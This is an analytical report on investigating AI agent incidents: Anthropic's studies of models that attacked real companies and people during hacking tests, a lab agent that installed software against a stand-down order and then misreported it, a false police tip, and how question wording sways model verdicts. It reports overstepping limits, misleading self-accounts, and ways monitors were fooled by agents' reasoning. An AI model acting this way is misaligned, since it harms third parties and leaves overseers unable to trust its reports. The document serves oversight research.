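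Part of this pattern may be an artefact of memory. Long runs outgrow the amount of text a model can handle, so the harness periodically replaces older material with a summary, a step called compaction. The rate dropped to near zero after the first compaction and jumped back to about 40 percent after the second. Each compaction changed the text the model was given without any change in outside events.

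The answers also depended on who would supposedly read them. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13 percent of answers under normal conditions and in 27 percent when the question described the answer as a private note that the operators would not see. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model suppresses such concerns when communicating with humans, though it does not consider the effect large.

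Another explanation is that an offer of privacy implies there is something to confess, and a model may respond by producing a doubt it did not have before. A useful control would make the same offer in an exercise that really was sealed off. If admissions doubled there too, the private wording would be drawing them out regardless of the facts. Under either explanation, the result is a problem for anyone who relies on a single interview. Even with the private wording, nearly three quarters of the answers contained no acknowledgement.

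When Mythos 5 had conceded some chance of harm, usually in a hedge such as "10% chance", Anthropic then asked it why it was continuing. In 56 percent of these cases, the model withdrew the admission and said the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7 percent of them.

In one published exchange, Mythos 5 had put the probability that its target was real at 5 percent. The questioner pointed out that it had also said it would not take this step against a real target, and asked why it was proceeding. Mythos 5 called the 5 percent "a lazy hedge", lowered it to 1–2 percent or less, and explained that it was only registering a throwaway account. It had received no new evidence between the two estimates, and the lower one made it easier to continue.

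Anthropic argues that because such answers contradict each other, at least one cannot be an honest report of the model's beliefs. But Mythos 5 may have had no settled estimate to report, in which case it improvised both numbers. The contradiction is good evidence that the answers are unreliable, but weaker evidence that the model lied. Anthropic did not find that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading.

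### Opus 4.7 changes its answer

Opus 4.7 changed its answers in the opposite direction under questioning. It first claimed authorization in 75 percent of answers. The researchers then asked who specifically had granted it, whether the grant covered a real company's production system on the public internet, and what the model should do now if it could not point to a specific grant. After these questions, it conceded in 100 percent of samples that its actions were not permitted.

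In the example that Anthropic published, Opus 4.7 had just estimated a 95 percent chance that it was authorized, reasoning that taking part in the exercise was itself the authorization. A moment later it answered that it should have stopped as soon as it realized it had reached a real system. It listed the actions it should not have taken, including a command that had probably deleted a real person's account, and stopped pursuing the flag.

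This confession may not show insight, because the question gives away the expected answer. Opus 4.7 had relied on the possibility that the company had an arrangement with the organizers. The question describes the target as "a real company's production system", implies that no grant exists, and asks what the model ought to do instead. A model that tends to agree with its questioner could produce this confession without reconsidering anything. Because every run conceded, the question cannot distinguish a model that has seen its mistake from one that is going along.

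Anthropic does not report putting the same question to Opus 4.7 in an exercise where a real company had agreed to be attacked and the transcript recorded its consent. A model with insight would cite that consent. If Opus 4.7 confessed there too, its confession in the actual incident would be very weak evidence of insight.

The concession was correct, however, and Opus 4.7 supplied details from the transcript that were not in the question. Leading questions also don't make every model confess. Mythos 5 admitted bias in only about 23 percent of answers when asked about its own conduct right after committing to the upload.

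The internal research model falls somewhere in between. Anthropic told it that it had treated signs of a simulation as decisive while explaining away signs of the real internet, and asked whether that was biased. This question was as leading as the one put to Opus 4.7. All the answers conceded at least some bias, but only 60 percent conceded it fully, and 28 percent also concluded that the environment was real. In one reply, the model accepted most of the criticism but defended how it had handled a security certificate. Varied answers like these are more informative than a unanimous yes. Fresh copies of the model also classed the same observations as real about twice as often, which gave Anthropic evidence of the bias that did not depend on a confession.

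Opus 4.7's reversal most plausibly means that it could apply the rule about permission once somebody raised it. The reversal doesn't show that the model was thinking about permission during the attack. When Anthropic replayed key moments of the run, the model's reasoning questioned ownership or authorization in only 1.5 percent of cases. Investigators don't need the model's admission to establish that the attack was unauthorized, because the real company had never agreed to take part.

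### Resampling as a test of motive

Investigators can use resampling to test a stated motive without deciding whether to believe it. If an agent really went ahead because it thought it had permission, adding evidence against permission should stop it, and adding unrelated evidence should not.

Opus 4.7 had called its target real and had also treated it as part of the exercise. Anthropic therefore made one edit about realism and two about permission. For realism, it inserted into the transcript a domain registration record showing that the company had existed for years. The permission edits were a banner in the company's own system stating that access was not allowed and a more forceful note to the same effect in the user's turn. A grader model then counted how often Opus 4.7 still acted against the real company.

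| Edit to the transcript | Only read pages or data | Changed data, scanned, or tried to get past a login | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 20.8% | about 69% |
| Registration record | 50% | 16.7% | about 67% |
| Banner forbidding access | 20.8% | 2.1% | about 23% |
| Note in the user's turn | 0% | 0% | 0% |

All these percentages are multiples of 1/48, which suggests 48 re-runs for each condition. If so, the registration record changed the outcome of only one run. The banner had a large effect, especially on the more aggressive actions, and the note stopped the model completely. We would expect this pattern if the model's actions depended on whether it had permission rather than on whether the target was real. The pattern is better evidence for this than the 75 percent of answers in which Opus 4.7 claimed to be authorized.

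The experiment shows that Opus 4.7 would respect a clear prohibition, which is important for preventing a repeat, but it can't show that the model attacked because it believed it had permission. A banner that forbids access is an order as well as evidence, so an agent that had never considered permission might obey it just as readily as one that had sincerely believed it was authorized.

Mythos 5 gave a different reason for its conduct, which was that everything around it was simulated. If that belief made the attack acceptable to it, stronger signs of reality should have made it hesitate. Anthropic added such signs, including genuine-looking certificate information, just before the model committed to its plan. The share of runs in which Mythos 5 remarked that the target might be real rose from about 11 percent to 88 percent, but the share in which it acted outside its sandbox stayed at about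 45 percent. In one run, it noted that the registry looked like either a real one or a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

When Mythos 5 was told outright, in a line of the tool output, that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, it never uploaded the package by the original route, although in 22 percent of runs it looked for a simulated registry to use instead. So its belief in a simulation affected its actions. It seems to have needed only the possibility of a simulation to continue. That fits Anthropic's charge of recklessness well, but it does not establish that the model secretly knew the host was real.

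Anthropic also tested momentum, an explanation Mythos 5 had never offered, by inserting a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped in 90 percent of runs when the reminder came last in the transcript, but in only 40 percent when three of its own turns followed the reminder. The rule was identical and still in view, but a few steps of continued work weakened its effect. Follow-up questions probably would not have uncovered this, because the model would have had to notice it first.

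Anthropic also examined the models' internal activity, using tools that turn it into words. At 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 explicitly referred to a simulation, one tool produced text to the effect that the environment was real. These tools can make things up, and Anthropic treats the results as weak support at most. Another set of readings described the model as "building a justification for continuing", but Anthropic points out that the model was writing an argument for continuing, so the tool may only have been describing the text.

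### The model that stopped

Resampling most damaged the assessment of the internal research model, which had looked best in the July report. Anthropic reran the model from the point where it had recognized a real company, allowing up to ten actions each time. It backed off in only 5.5 percent of runs, so the restraint that had helped support the July verdict was apparently unusual.

The model's chance of eventually stopping could be well above the low figure, which covers only ten actions. If each stretch of ten actions carried an independent 5.5 percent chance of stopping, the model would stop within a hundred actions about 43 percent of the time. But if a model that has decided to continue tends to stick to its decision, the chance could be far lower. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

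The model's explanation that it stopped because the company was real was broadly right. It never backed off when the researchers replaced the company's name with a fictitious one, and it always did when they began its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real. However, it usually didn't stop even when the company was real.

The model's statements about hypothetical cases were less dependable, and would have wrongly reassured an investigator who relied on them alone. Anthropic asked whether it would still take its next step if it knew for certain the target was real. In 225 of 300 answers, it said it would not. In 210 of those 225, it continued with the task anyway, usually by arguing that the target was simulated or by narrowing its plan.

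In one experiment, the researchers changed the instructions so that the model could end the exercise without penalty if it gave a valid reason, such as a broken environment. In every run, it then quit within four turns of finding its target gone. This suggests that the model had originally kept going partly because it had no acceptable way to stop. A reviewer who looked only for bad intent, or blamed only the network configuration, would miss this cause.

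Resampling also has weaknesses. The inserted text never perfectly matches the original environment, and in longer re-runs another Claude model has to invent the outside systems' replies. The transcript also still contains whatever the model had already done wrong. Anthropic says that in practice it trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers most, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. But it has the most confidence in its graders when they compare conditions, as resampling does. For a question about motive, the case for comparison seems stronger, since familiarity with the models' explanations did not prevent the mistake in July.

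### METR's investigation

These results come from a developer examining its own models, mostly using language models as graders, and it could not check all of their output. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of all four incidents, with an initial term of eight weeks that the parties can extend. METR gets transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's staff may share confidential information with it. In July, Anthropic said it was discussing access that would let METR sample from the models. According to The Decoder, METR thinks investigators need to run the models themselves and try to reproduce the behaviour.

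METR appears not to have published its findings as of early December 2026. In October it published a shorter document that readers could mistake for them, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). That review was based solely on Anthropic's internal August report, with none of the access promised for the incident investigation. Outsiders can check part of Anthropic's reading because the company has released the Mythos 5 transcript. Nobody outside the company has yet reported whether Opus 4.7 would confess in response to the same leading question if it were innocent.

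### A deployed agent's accounts of one installation

A smaller incident shows how an agent's story can change when investigators only ask questions afterwards, without cutting transcripts or re-running anything. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) describes a university laboratory that used six AI agents in its daily work. The main agent ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and had unrestricted command-line access. A second agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, reviewed its work.

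The laboratory's head, also one of the paper's authors, had asked both agents about a new software tool. The main agent recommended "immediate installation". The reviewing agent objected, the head agreed to wait, and the main agent acknowledged an order to stand down. Six hours later the head forwarded a social media thread about the same tool for discussion and asked whether there were any insights from the day. The main agent proposed the tool as the solution to the laboratory's technical problems.

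The head answered "Continué", meaning roughly "go on". The agent replied that it would install the tool "with your approval" and started in the same turn. When the installer asked for confirmation, the agent ran it again with an option that skipped the question. This added 107 components and overwrote the registry of the laboratory's own components. The agent then installed a system-wide package and tried a command that needed administrator rights, which the system refused. Twelve minutes after forwarding the thread, the head noticed and told the agent to stop.

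The agent gave three accounts of the incident. When challenged on the spot with "I did not approve it", it admitted an error and said it had misread "continué" as permission. About 18 hours later, it wrote to the reviewing agent without being asked. This time it did not mention permission, but said that the installation "failed because a necessary dependency" was missing and that the laboratory needed a better way to manage dependencies. Later, in a structured debrief led by the head of the laboratory, the agent said it had overridden a direct order, called this "a catastrophic error" and attributed it to "a classic case of motivated reasoning".

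Cuadros and Maiga focus on the contrast between the unprompted message and the debrief, and conclude that investigators should use structured elicitation because an unprompted report may simply repeat the outlook the agent had during the incident. But the agent first admitted an unauthorized act when a person accused it, then described a technical fault when it chose its own subject, and admitted the unauthorized act again when a person asked about it, so it did not progress from ignorance to understanding. The audience also differed, and the paper does not establish whether the first exchange was still in the agent's context when it wrote the message.

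The message was also wrong. The agent reported that it had failed to install the tool's components, but all 107 were on the disk. A reader who trusted the message would have had no reason to clean anything up. The reviewing agent found the system-wide package by listing the installed software itself, but it missed the 107 components and the damaged registry. A forensic review found both three days after the incident.

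The debrief is much more useful to an investigator looking for broken rules, but it is not obviously more accurate about motive. The agent begins its reconstruction with "My flawed logic was likely", which sounds like a guess. It places the order to stand down "earlier that day", but the reasoning it attributes to itself refers to information available "yesterday". None of the published excerpts mentions the overwritten registry, so even a long and contrite account left out some of the worst damage.

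The agent's vocabulary is also a problem, because it resembles the paper's. The agent blames "a critical weighting error" brought on by a "persuasive article", and the paper calls the failure "directive weighting error" and its trigger "ambient persuasion". The authors may have borrowed these terms from the agent, or the questions may have suggested them to it, so the agreement between the debrief and the authors' theory can't count as independent support for the theory. The authors do treat the debrief as a narrative shaped by the questions, and they base their timeline on logs.

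They also acknowledge the case's other limits. It is a single incident, with one model, in an unusually permissive setup. The agent had instructions both to ask first when uncertain and to "be resourceful before asking", and no written policy covered software installation. The system had been running for only about two weeks, too short a time to estimate how often such incidents happen. The agent had already wanted the tool, so the forwarded thread may have had little effect on its decision. The head of the laboratory built the system, took part in the incident and then analysed it.

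The case shows that an unprompted report can leave out a violation that the same agent will admit when asked, but not whether the debrief uncovered the agent's reasons or supplied them. To find out, the laboratory could have debriefed several copies of the agent from the same log, asking some about authority and persuasion and others, in equal detail, about dependencies and error messages. If the second group produced an equally fluent story about poor package management, the interview's structure would explain much of the confession. Cuadros and Maiga did not run this comparison.

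## What the reviewer is shown and what is left out

Investigators influence a verdict before they ask anything, because they choose what the reviewer reads. For its September assessment, Anthropic measured how showing a model only a tool result changes its interpretation of that result, and how hiding the agent's reasoning changes how often a reviewer raises an alarm. The company had missed one of its four incidents in July because its search passed over the relevant transcripts.

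### Tool results read one at a time

While Mythos 5 was publishing its malicious package, it repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation in its reasoning. To test whether the model could recognize signs of a real system, Anthropic showed fresh instances of Mythos 5 one tool output at a time, without the preceding context, and asked whether it was evidence of a real system or a simulated one. These instances labelled 79 percent of the outputs as signs of a real system. In the original run, Anthropic found that the model clearly did so in its reasoning for only three outputs, about 1 percent. It treated 72 percent as part of the simulation and did not address the question for the other 27 percent.

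The gap was smaller for the internal research model. Anthropic looked at the stretch in which that model was testing whether its internet connection was real. Fresh instances read 66 percent of the evidence as real. In its original reasoning, the model had labelled 31 percent real, 38 percent simulated and 24 percent ambiguous, and had taken no position on the rest. Anthropic attributes the smaller gap partly to the research model actively debating the question, which Mythos 5 hardly did.

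These results suggest that a model reading a whole transcript absorbs the agent's interpretation along with the evidence, as GPT-5.6 Sol seemed to do in the Hugging Face investigation. But the fresh instances differed from the acting models in two ways, because they lacked the long context and were also asked a direct question. Anthropic didn't ask the acting models anything and only counted remarks they happened to make. A model might pass over the meaning of a tool result that it would classify correctly if asked.

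Outputs on which the reasoning took no position account for little of the gap. Excluding them raises the share labelled real only from 1.1 to about 1.5 percent for Mythos 5, and from 31 to 33 percent for the research model. A direct question could still matter by prompting the model to consider a possibility it would not have raised itself.

Researchers could separate the effect of the question from that of the context by pausing the original transcript after each tool output and asking Mythos 5 the same question that the fresh instances got. If it called close to 79 percent of the outputs real, the question would explain most of the gap, whereas a figure near zero would mean that the context explains most of it. As a second control, researchers could give fresh instances the outputs of an exercise that really was sealed off. If the instances called most of those real too, the 79 percent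 would mainly reflect a tendency to assume that tool outputs are real.

Anthropic's follow-up questions come close to the first control, since Mythos 5 became much less willing to admit possible harm as the run went on. Context can therefore change the answers a lot even when the model is asked directly. However, this question was about the consequences of the model's actions, which changed during the run, not about what a particular output meant.

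In the re-runs with added signs of a real or simulated system, Anthropic also asked Mythos 5 a question about harm. The model acknowledged a possible effect on real people or systems in 10 percent of unedited runs, 17 percent of runs with signs of a real system and 3 percent of runs with signs of a simulation. The margins of error for the first two figures overlap, so the signs of a real system may have had little effect on these answers.

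Context doesn't always cause errors, though. Mythos 5's instructions stated that it had no internet access, and at first it had good reason to believe them. Suppose it began 99 percent sure that everything it could reach was simulated, and that a real system was four times as likely as a simulated one to produce each tool output it saw. After one output, it should still have been 96 percent sure of the simulation. A fresh instance that saw the same output without the instructions should have answered "real", and both would have reasoned correctly from the information they had.

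But the doubts should have accumulated. On the same invented figures, five independent outputs would have raised the chance of a real system to 91 percent. Since three cases made up about 1 percent of the outputs Anthropic counted, there were a few hundred in total, so the false instruction can excuse only the earliest of Mythos 5's readings. A reviewer that sees each output alone avoids the agent's bias but can't combine evidence across outputs either.

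### Editing the record and keeping the question

AISI tested more directly how missing facts affect a verdict. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied the most serious run in AISI's July incident, in which Mythos 5 attacked the maintainer of a public code repository. The maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, but Mythos 5 had decided that the maintainer was a character in the exercise.

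The researchers made up to 16 edits to the summary that had replaced the older part of the transcript just before Mythos 5 submitted malicious code. Some edits added facts, such as that the task had never named the maintainer's account. Others removed details that Mythos 5 had cited as signs that the situation was staged. The researchers then either let Mythos 5 continue, with another model inventing the replies to its commands, or asked it fixed questions about the maintainer and the scope of the test.

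It took about four edits to the record, on average, before Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. The question and the attack stayed the same, so a few lines of the record were enough to reverse the verdict. But some of those lines nearly gave the answer, including one that placed the maintainer outside the authorized targets. The experiment is good evidence that verdicts depend on what the record contains, but we can't use it to estimate how much ordinary evidence a reviewer needs.

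The effect also depended on the model. Most of the other models that Järviniemi and colleagues tested consistently said that the attack would harm a real person, with or without the edits. An investigator who suspects that a record is incomplete could therefore learn something by comparing several models' verdicts on it, though agreement wouldn't prove that nothing was missing.

Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run with all 16 edits, even though it usually condemned the attack when asked. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued in three of 25 runs.

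Letting Mythos 5 look for the missing facts itself did not help either. In a separate experiment, the researchers told models to investigate whether the maintainer was real. Mythos 5 concluded in every run that the maintainer was simulated, while the other models usually concluded the opposite. The investigation took place in a simulated environment, so it is unclear what a careful investigator should have concluded.

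Mythos 5 may have persisted partly because of how it handled weak evidence. When the researchers asked it whether the maintainer was real, 90 percent of its answers cited a file in the repository called CLAUDE.md, which gives instructions to Anthropic's coding assistant. Mythos 5 took the file as a sign that the exercise's designers had planted an AI-run account. But many human programmers use AI assistants, so the file is about as likely to appear in a real project as in a staged one and should hardly affect the verdict. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 faulty arguments of this kind, all favouring the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

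In the same investigation's 25 runs with all 16 edits, Mythos 5 became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as its attack went on. To check whether it had found new evidence for this, the researchers gave Claude Opus 5, a newer model, the tool calls and results from each run but withheld Mythos 5's reasoning. They asked Opus 5 whether the results made a link between the maintainer and the exercise more or less likely. Opus 5 found evidence against a link in 18 runs, no evidence either way in six, and evidence for a link in one.

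This makes it unlikely that new evidence explains the change in Mythos 5's answers. It doesn't show that removing the reasoning improved the review, because the researchers did not repeat the review with the reasoning included. They also used Opus 5 to invent the tool results, so it was judging evidence it had written.

### Reviews with and without the agent's reasoning

Anthropic did run that comparison on one of its monitors, which reviews transcripts after the event. The monitor uses Claude Opus 4.8 to look for sabotage and extreme recklessness, then applies a second filter. Given the full transcript of the package attack, it flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions and would probably have missed the incident. When the researchers removed the chain of thought and left the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, it flagged about 50 percent. Anthropic concludes that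 Mythos 5's talk of a simulation had led the monitor to treat the activity as permitted.

Removing the reasoning would have had the opposite effect in the research model's case. The monitor caught that incident, but Anthropic thinks it would probably have missed it if the model had not noticed the harm and described it in its reasoning. The monitor flagged nothing in the user's messages, the tool calls or their results, perhaps because the intrusion looked like the exercise the model was supposed to be doing. Anthropic reports a similar problem with the classifier that blocks dangerous actions in its coding product, Claude Code. It would have stopped 66 percent of Mythos 5's actions but only 7 percent of the research model's.

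An investigator who removes an agent's written reasoning may remove admissions along with excuses. Neither version of the transcript would have let this monitor catch both incidents. In the Opus 4.7 incident, where the model had openly described its target as a real company's website, the monitor flagged about half of the actions during the attack.

The jump from 1 to 50 percent shows how strongly the reasoning affected the monitor, but not how accurate the monitor was without it. The models were supposed to be hacking something, so a reviewer that sees only their commands may well flag legitimate work too. Anthropic's cyber classifiers, which block hacking in its public products, give some idea of the problem. When they scored the actions alone, they flagged more than 40 percent of turns in each of the three main incidents, and many of those turns came before the model had reached the public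 internet. The classifiers have a different purpose from the monitor, so the monitor's rate of false alarms could be much lower. Anthropic could measure that rate by running both versions of the review on exercises that stayed sealed off.

An investigator also can't count on finding an admission. When models continued the attack on the maintainer, Järviniemi and colleagues found reasoning about harm to real people or systems in 11 to 57 percent of runs, depending on the model. Even for the model with the highest share, a reviewer that relied on such remarks would have found none in 43 percent of the attacks.

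The rates were higher in a larger evaluation with 100 invented hacking scenarios, ranging from 40 percent of attacks by Mythos 5 to 99 percent by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But GPT-6 Astra also stated in 89 percent of its runs that its tool results were fabricated. A reviewer shown its reasoning would usually see both a warning about real harm and a reason to dismiss it. The reason was correct in this evaluation because the environments were simulated, but a reviewer that always accepts it would also accept it from a model that was wrong.

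### Summaries that replace the record

An investigator who saves space by giving a reviewer the agent's own summary can pass on the agent's verdict as though it were background information. Before making any of their 16 edits, Järviniemi and colleagues had to correct the summary from the original run, because it used words such as "persona" and "sim" for real people and real parts of the internet. The baseline in AISI's experiment was therefore fairer to the maintainer than the text Mythos 5 had produced.

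A summary can also contain words that the agent never produced. In some of AISI's runs, the record held a summary of the agent's reasoning instead of the full text. Between 15 and 45 percent of these transcripts, depending on the model, contained a refusal to continue with the task, as had happened in the original incident. The researchers believe that the model writing the summaries produced these refusals in response to the hacking content.

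A reviewer could easily attribute such a refusal to the agent. It might then conclude from another model's words that the agent had recognized the attack as wrong and gone ahead anyway, which is a serious finding about intent. The full reasoning would show who refused, but an investigator with only the summaries may have no way to tell.

### Choosing which transcripts to review

A review can miss an incident because the reviewer never receives the transcript. For the July report, Anthropic used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The agents missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff discovered the missing set in August while collecting transcripts for METR, and in it they found the fourth incident, a break-in from January.

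Better instructions for the reviewer would not have helped, because the problem arose before the review began. In the Hugging Face investigation, too, a larger set of transcripts changed the account of how the attack started.

Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including many tests unrelated to hacking and runs from training. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2 percent of the total, for Claude to review. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

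Even a very accurate reviewer would produce a lot of false alarms at that scale. If Claude wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of the 9.2 million transcripts, people would have 9,200 false alarms to check. At fifteen minutes each, that would take 2,300 hours, more than a year of full-time work. The four incidents involved seven runs, so even if Claude flagged all seven, there would be about 1,300 false alarms for each real case. To keep false alarms below 100, Claude could wrongly flag no more than about one in 92,000 transcripts. Anthropic does not give Claude's error rate. A developer can reduce the workload by flagging only the most serious-looking cases, but it will then miss more of the ambiguous ones.

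The scan found the four known incidents, but this is only modest evidence that it missed nothing. A scan that detects half of all incidents would find any given four of them about one time in sixteen. Anthropic also designed this scan after learning what the four incidents looked like. More than 470 million transcripts never reached Claude, and the first stage would have excluded any incident that left no sign of internet access.

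The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that few other developers could search on this scale, and that Anthropic still took until August to find an incident from January. It also notes that legal duties to report an AI incident begin when the company knows about it. A developer that searches narrowly may therefore learn months late, or never, that it has a duty to report.

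### Unintended actions on real websites

The results of a search depend as much on what it looks for as on where it looks. In August, Anthropic reported that it had run automated monitors over recent internal evaluations to find sandboxes with faulty settings or models that had broken out of a sandbox. But an agent with permission to browse the web can cause trouble without breaking out of a sandbox.

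Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, describes several such cases. Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions on data that required an access token or a fee. They also used link-shortening services to get around limits on a web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the earlier break-ins, so they don't contradict its September statement that it had found nothing else as bad. However, a reader of that statement could still have formed too favourable an impression.

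In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It landed on a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and filled in the police tip form. It wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the scene, although the website gave no description of the killer.

A verdict on this case depends heavily on which documents the reviewer has. The transcript and the web page are enough to establish that the tip was false, but judging whether the model broke a rule also requires its instructions. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions prohibited Claude from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but not from submitting forms. A reviewer who has these instructions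 would have to decide whether a false murder tip counts as destructive, while one who doesn't might assume that the model had ignored a ban.

The severity of the incident depends on records that Anthropic did not have. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them. The transcript would have been the same if a detective had spent a week on the tip.

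The police could not have started that check themselves, because they did not know an AI had sent the tip. Claude submitted it on July 18, and Anthropic told them 81 days later, on October 7. Bot Mutiny reports that the department called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

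## Experiments that keep the facts fixed and change the question

If a model gives different verdicts on the same incident when the question is reworded, the wording may be responsible, or the answer may have changed by chance. To tell which, researchers need to test many cases, keep the evidence identical and ask each question several times. One of the most thorough experiments of this kind used personal quarrels instead of agent transcripts.

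Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, collected 2,939 posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", where people describe a personal conflict and ask strangers who was wrong. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B each judged every post. The models could blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or ask for more information.

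Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then rewrote each post in eleven ways. Three were surface edits, such as removing a background sentence or adding a remark about the weather. Two changed the point of view. One of these turned the post into a neutral account of "the main person", and the other kept the first person but removed the forum's slang and ended with a question such as "Am I at fault?" The other six added a persuasion cue, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted". Two people checked 100 of the rewrites and agreed that all 100 preserved the core conflict.

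The researchers also changed the judging protocol, the instructions that accompanied the post. Normally the models gave a verdict and then explained it. One variant asked for the explanation first. Another moved the instructions to the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions separately from the user's message. In a third, the models received only the post, and another model sorted each free-form reply into one of the five categories.

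The table gives the share of verdicts that changed.

| Change | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek V3 | Qwen2.5 72B | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface edits | 7.3% | 7.1% | 8.2% | 7.6% | 7.5% |
| Persuasion cues | 12.1% | 10.7% | 10.6% | 10.0% | 10.8% |
| Point of view | 17.2% | 22.8% | 27.0% | 30.2% | 24.3% |
| Explanation first | 21% | 13% | 27% | 30% | 22.8% |
| Instructions in system prompt | 39% | 11% | 19% | 21% | 22.5% |
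| No request for a verdict | 47% | 53% | 51% | 69% | 55% |
| Nothing (three identical runs) | 3.9% | 6.2% | 13.4% | 9.8% | 8.3% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that surface edits changed verdicts little more than ordinary randomness did. This slightly understates the effect of the edits. The bottom row counts a post if any of three identical runs disagreed, while the rows for edited posts compare a single run with the majority verdict of three. The bottom row therefore overstates how often one more identical run would disagree with the majority. GPT-4.1 changed 7.3 percent of its verdicts after surface edits, nearly twice its figure for identical runs, so even trivial edits probably had some effect on it.

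The persuasion cues did not always push verdicts in the intended direction. In one post, the narrator had questioned a girlfriend's choice to drink caffeinated tea, which tended to make her anxious. Three of the four models blamed no one when they read the original post. When an edit replaced its closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three models blamed the narrator. Across all posts, such self-justification raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 percentage points, and a report that other people disapproved raised it by 4.3 points. These cues add a little information, so a changed verdict is not necessarily a mistake.

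### Why the protocol mattered so much

The protocol changes added no information, yet they changed more verdicts than most of the edits did. This is partly because the researchers tested protocols on 1,200 texts chosen so that GPT-4.1's four main verdicts were equally common. The protocol figures in the table come from the 100 unedited posts among those texts.

In the full collection, 56 percent of verdicts blamed the other party, and edits to the post changed only 8.9 percent of these. Edits changed 54 percent of the verdicts that blamed no one and 51 percent of those that blamed everyone. The balanced sample contained far more of these easily changed verdicts, so its flip rates would have been higher than those of the full collection whatever the researchers changed.

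The sample can't explain all of the changes in verdicts. GPT-4.1 changed 39 percent of its verdicts when the same instructions moved to the system prompt, about ten times its rate of change between identical runs on the full collection. Claude changed only 11 percent after the same move, so an investigator can't assume that a format safe for one model is safe for another.

In a borderline case, the verdict can depend on the format of the prompt. The models blamed only one side in 71 percent of judgements when they gave the verdict first, 67 percent when they explained first, and 79 percent when the instructions were in the system prompt. When they weren't asked for a verdict, they mostly offered support and practical advice. The share of replies that blamed only the narrator fell from 38 percent to 9 percent, and 21 percent of replies to the unedited posts contained no verdict.

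The 55 percent flip rate for that last condition is the least reliable figure in the table. In a check on 59 replies, the sorting model agreed with one human rater 48 percent of the time and with the other 56 percent, while the raters agreed with each other 68 percent of the time. Agreement was much higher on the simpler question of whether a reply blamed the narrator at all.

On that simpler question, the protocol changes mostly favoured the narrator, moving 1,715 verdicts from blaming the narrator to clearing them and 395 the other way, a ratio of 4.3 to 1. The free-form replies account for 775 of the first group and 100 of the second. Without them the ratio is still about 3.2 to 1, so the tilt doesn't come only from models comforting people who hadn't asked for a judgement.

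However, edits to the posts had the opposite effect, moving more verdicts towards blaming the narrator (5,426) than towards clearing them (3,283). Some of this difference probably arises because most verdicts in the full collection already cleared the narrator and could only move towards blame, whereas the balanced sample had many more that could move the other way. The 4.3 to 1 ratio is therefore poor evidence that models generally prefer to excuse people.

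Extra reasoning made verdicts only slightly more consistent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict under all three structured protocols in 69.2 percent of cases with extended reasoning and 67.8 percent without. For DeepSeek's reasoning and standard models, the figures were 61.3 and 58.6 percent.

Repeated runs were more useful because they showed which verdicts were fragile. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran 200 posts fifteen times each and measured the spread of verdicts with normalized entropy:

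NE = −(1 / ln 5) × Σ pₖ ln pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of runs that gave verdict k, and 5 is the number of possible verdicts. The score is 0 when all runs agree and 1 when they are spread evenly over the five verdicts. If ten runs give one verdict and five give another, the score is about 0.4. At that score, the researchers' statistical model predicts that an edit will change the verdict 35 to 55 percent of the time, compared with 15 to 25 percent at a score of 0.05. An investigator can therefore find many of the fragile cases by repeating the same question, without trying other wordings.

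Repeating a judgment and taking the majority verdict does not remove the effect of wording. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compared two prompts, one beginning "You are an impartial judge" and the other containing the phrase "a fair and unbiased evaluator" and step-by-step instructions. Two models each judged ten questions twenty times under each prompt, and for several questions the majority verdict differed between the prompts.

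### From quarrels to agent transcripts

In incident reviews too, the format of a question can decide a borderline verdict even when the evidence is identical. The scope of an agent's permission is often a borderline question.

The percentages do not apply to reviews of agent transcripts. A forum post is short, and the narrator's account is the only evidence. An agent's transcript also contains instructions and tool results that may contradict the agent, which should make some verdicts more stable. But a transcript can be thousands of times longer, so differently worded questions may lead a reviewer to rely on entirely different passages, which could make wording matter more. The experiment did not test either effect.

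The effect of self-justification may not carry over either. It slightly increased blame in the quarrels, whereas Anthropic's monitor flagged far fewer of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's excuses. A narrator who insists on being right may sound defensive, but Mythos 5 kept asserting that its targets were simulated, which would have been a good excuse if true.

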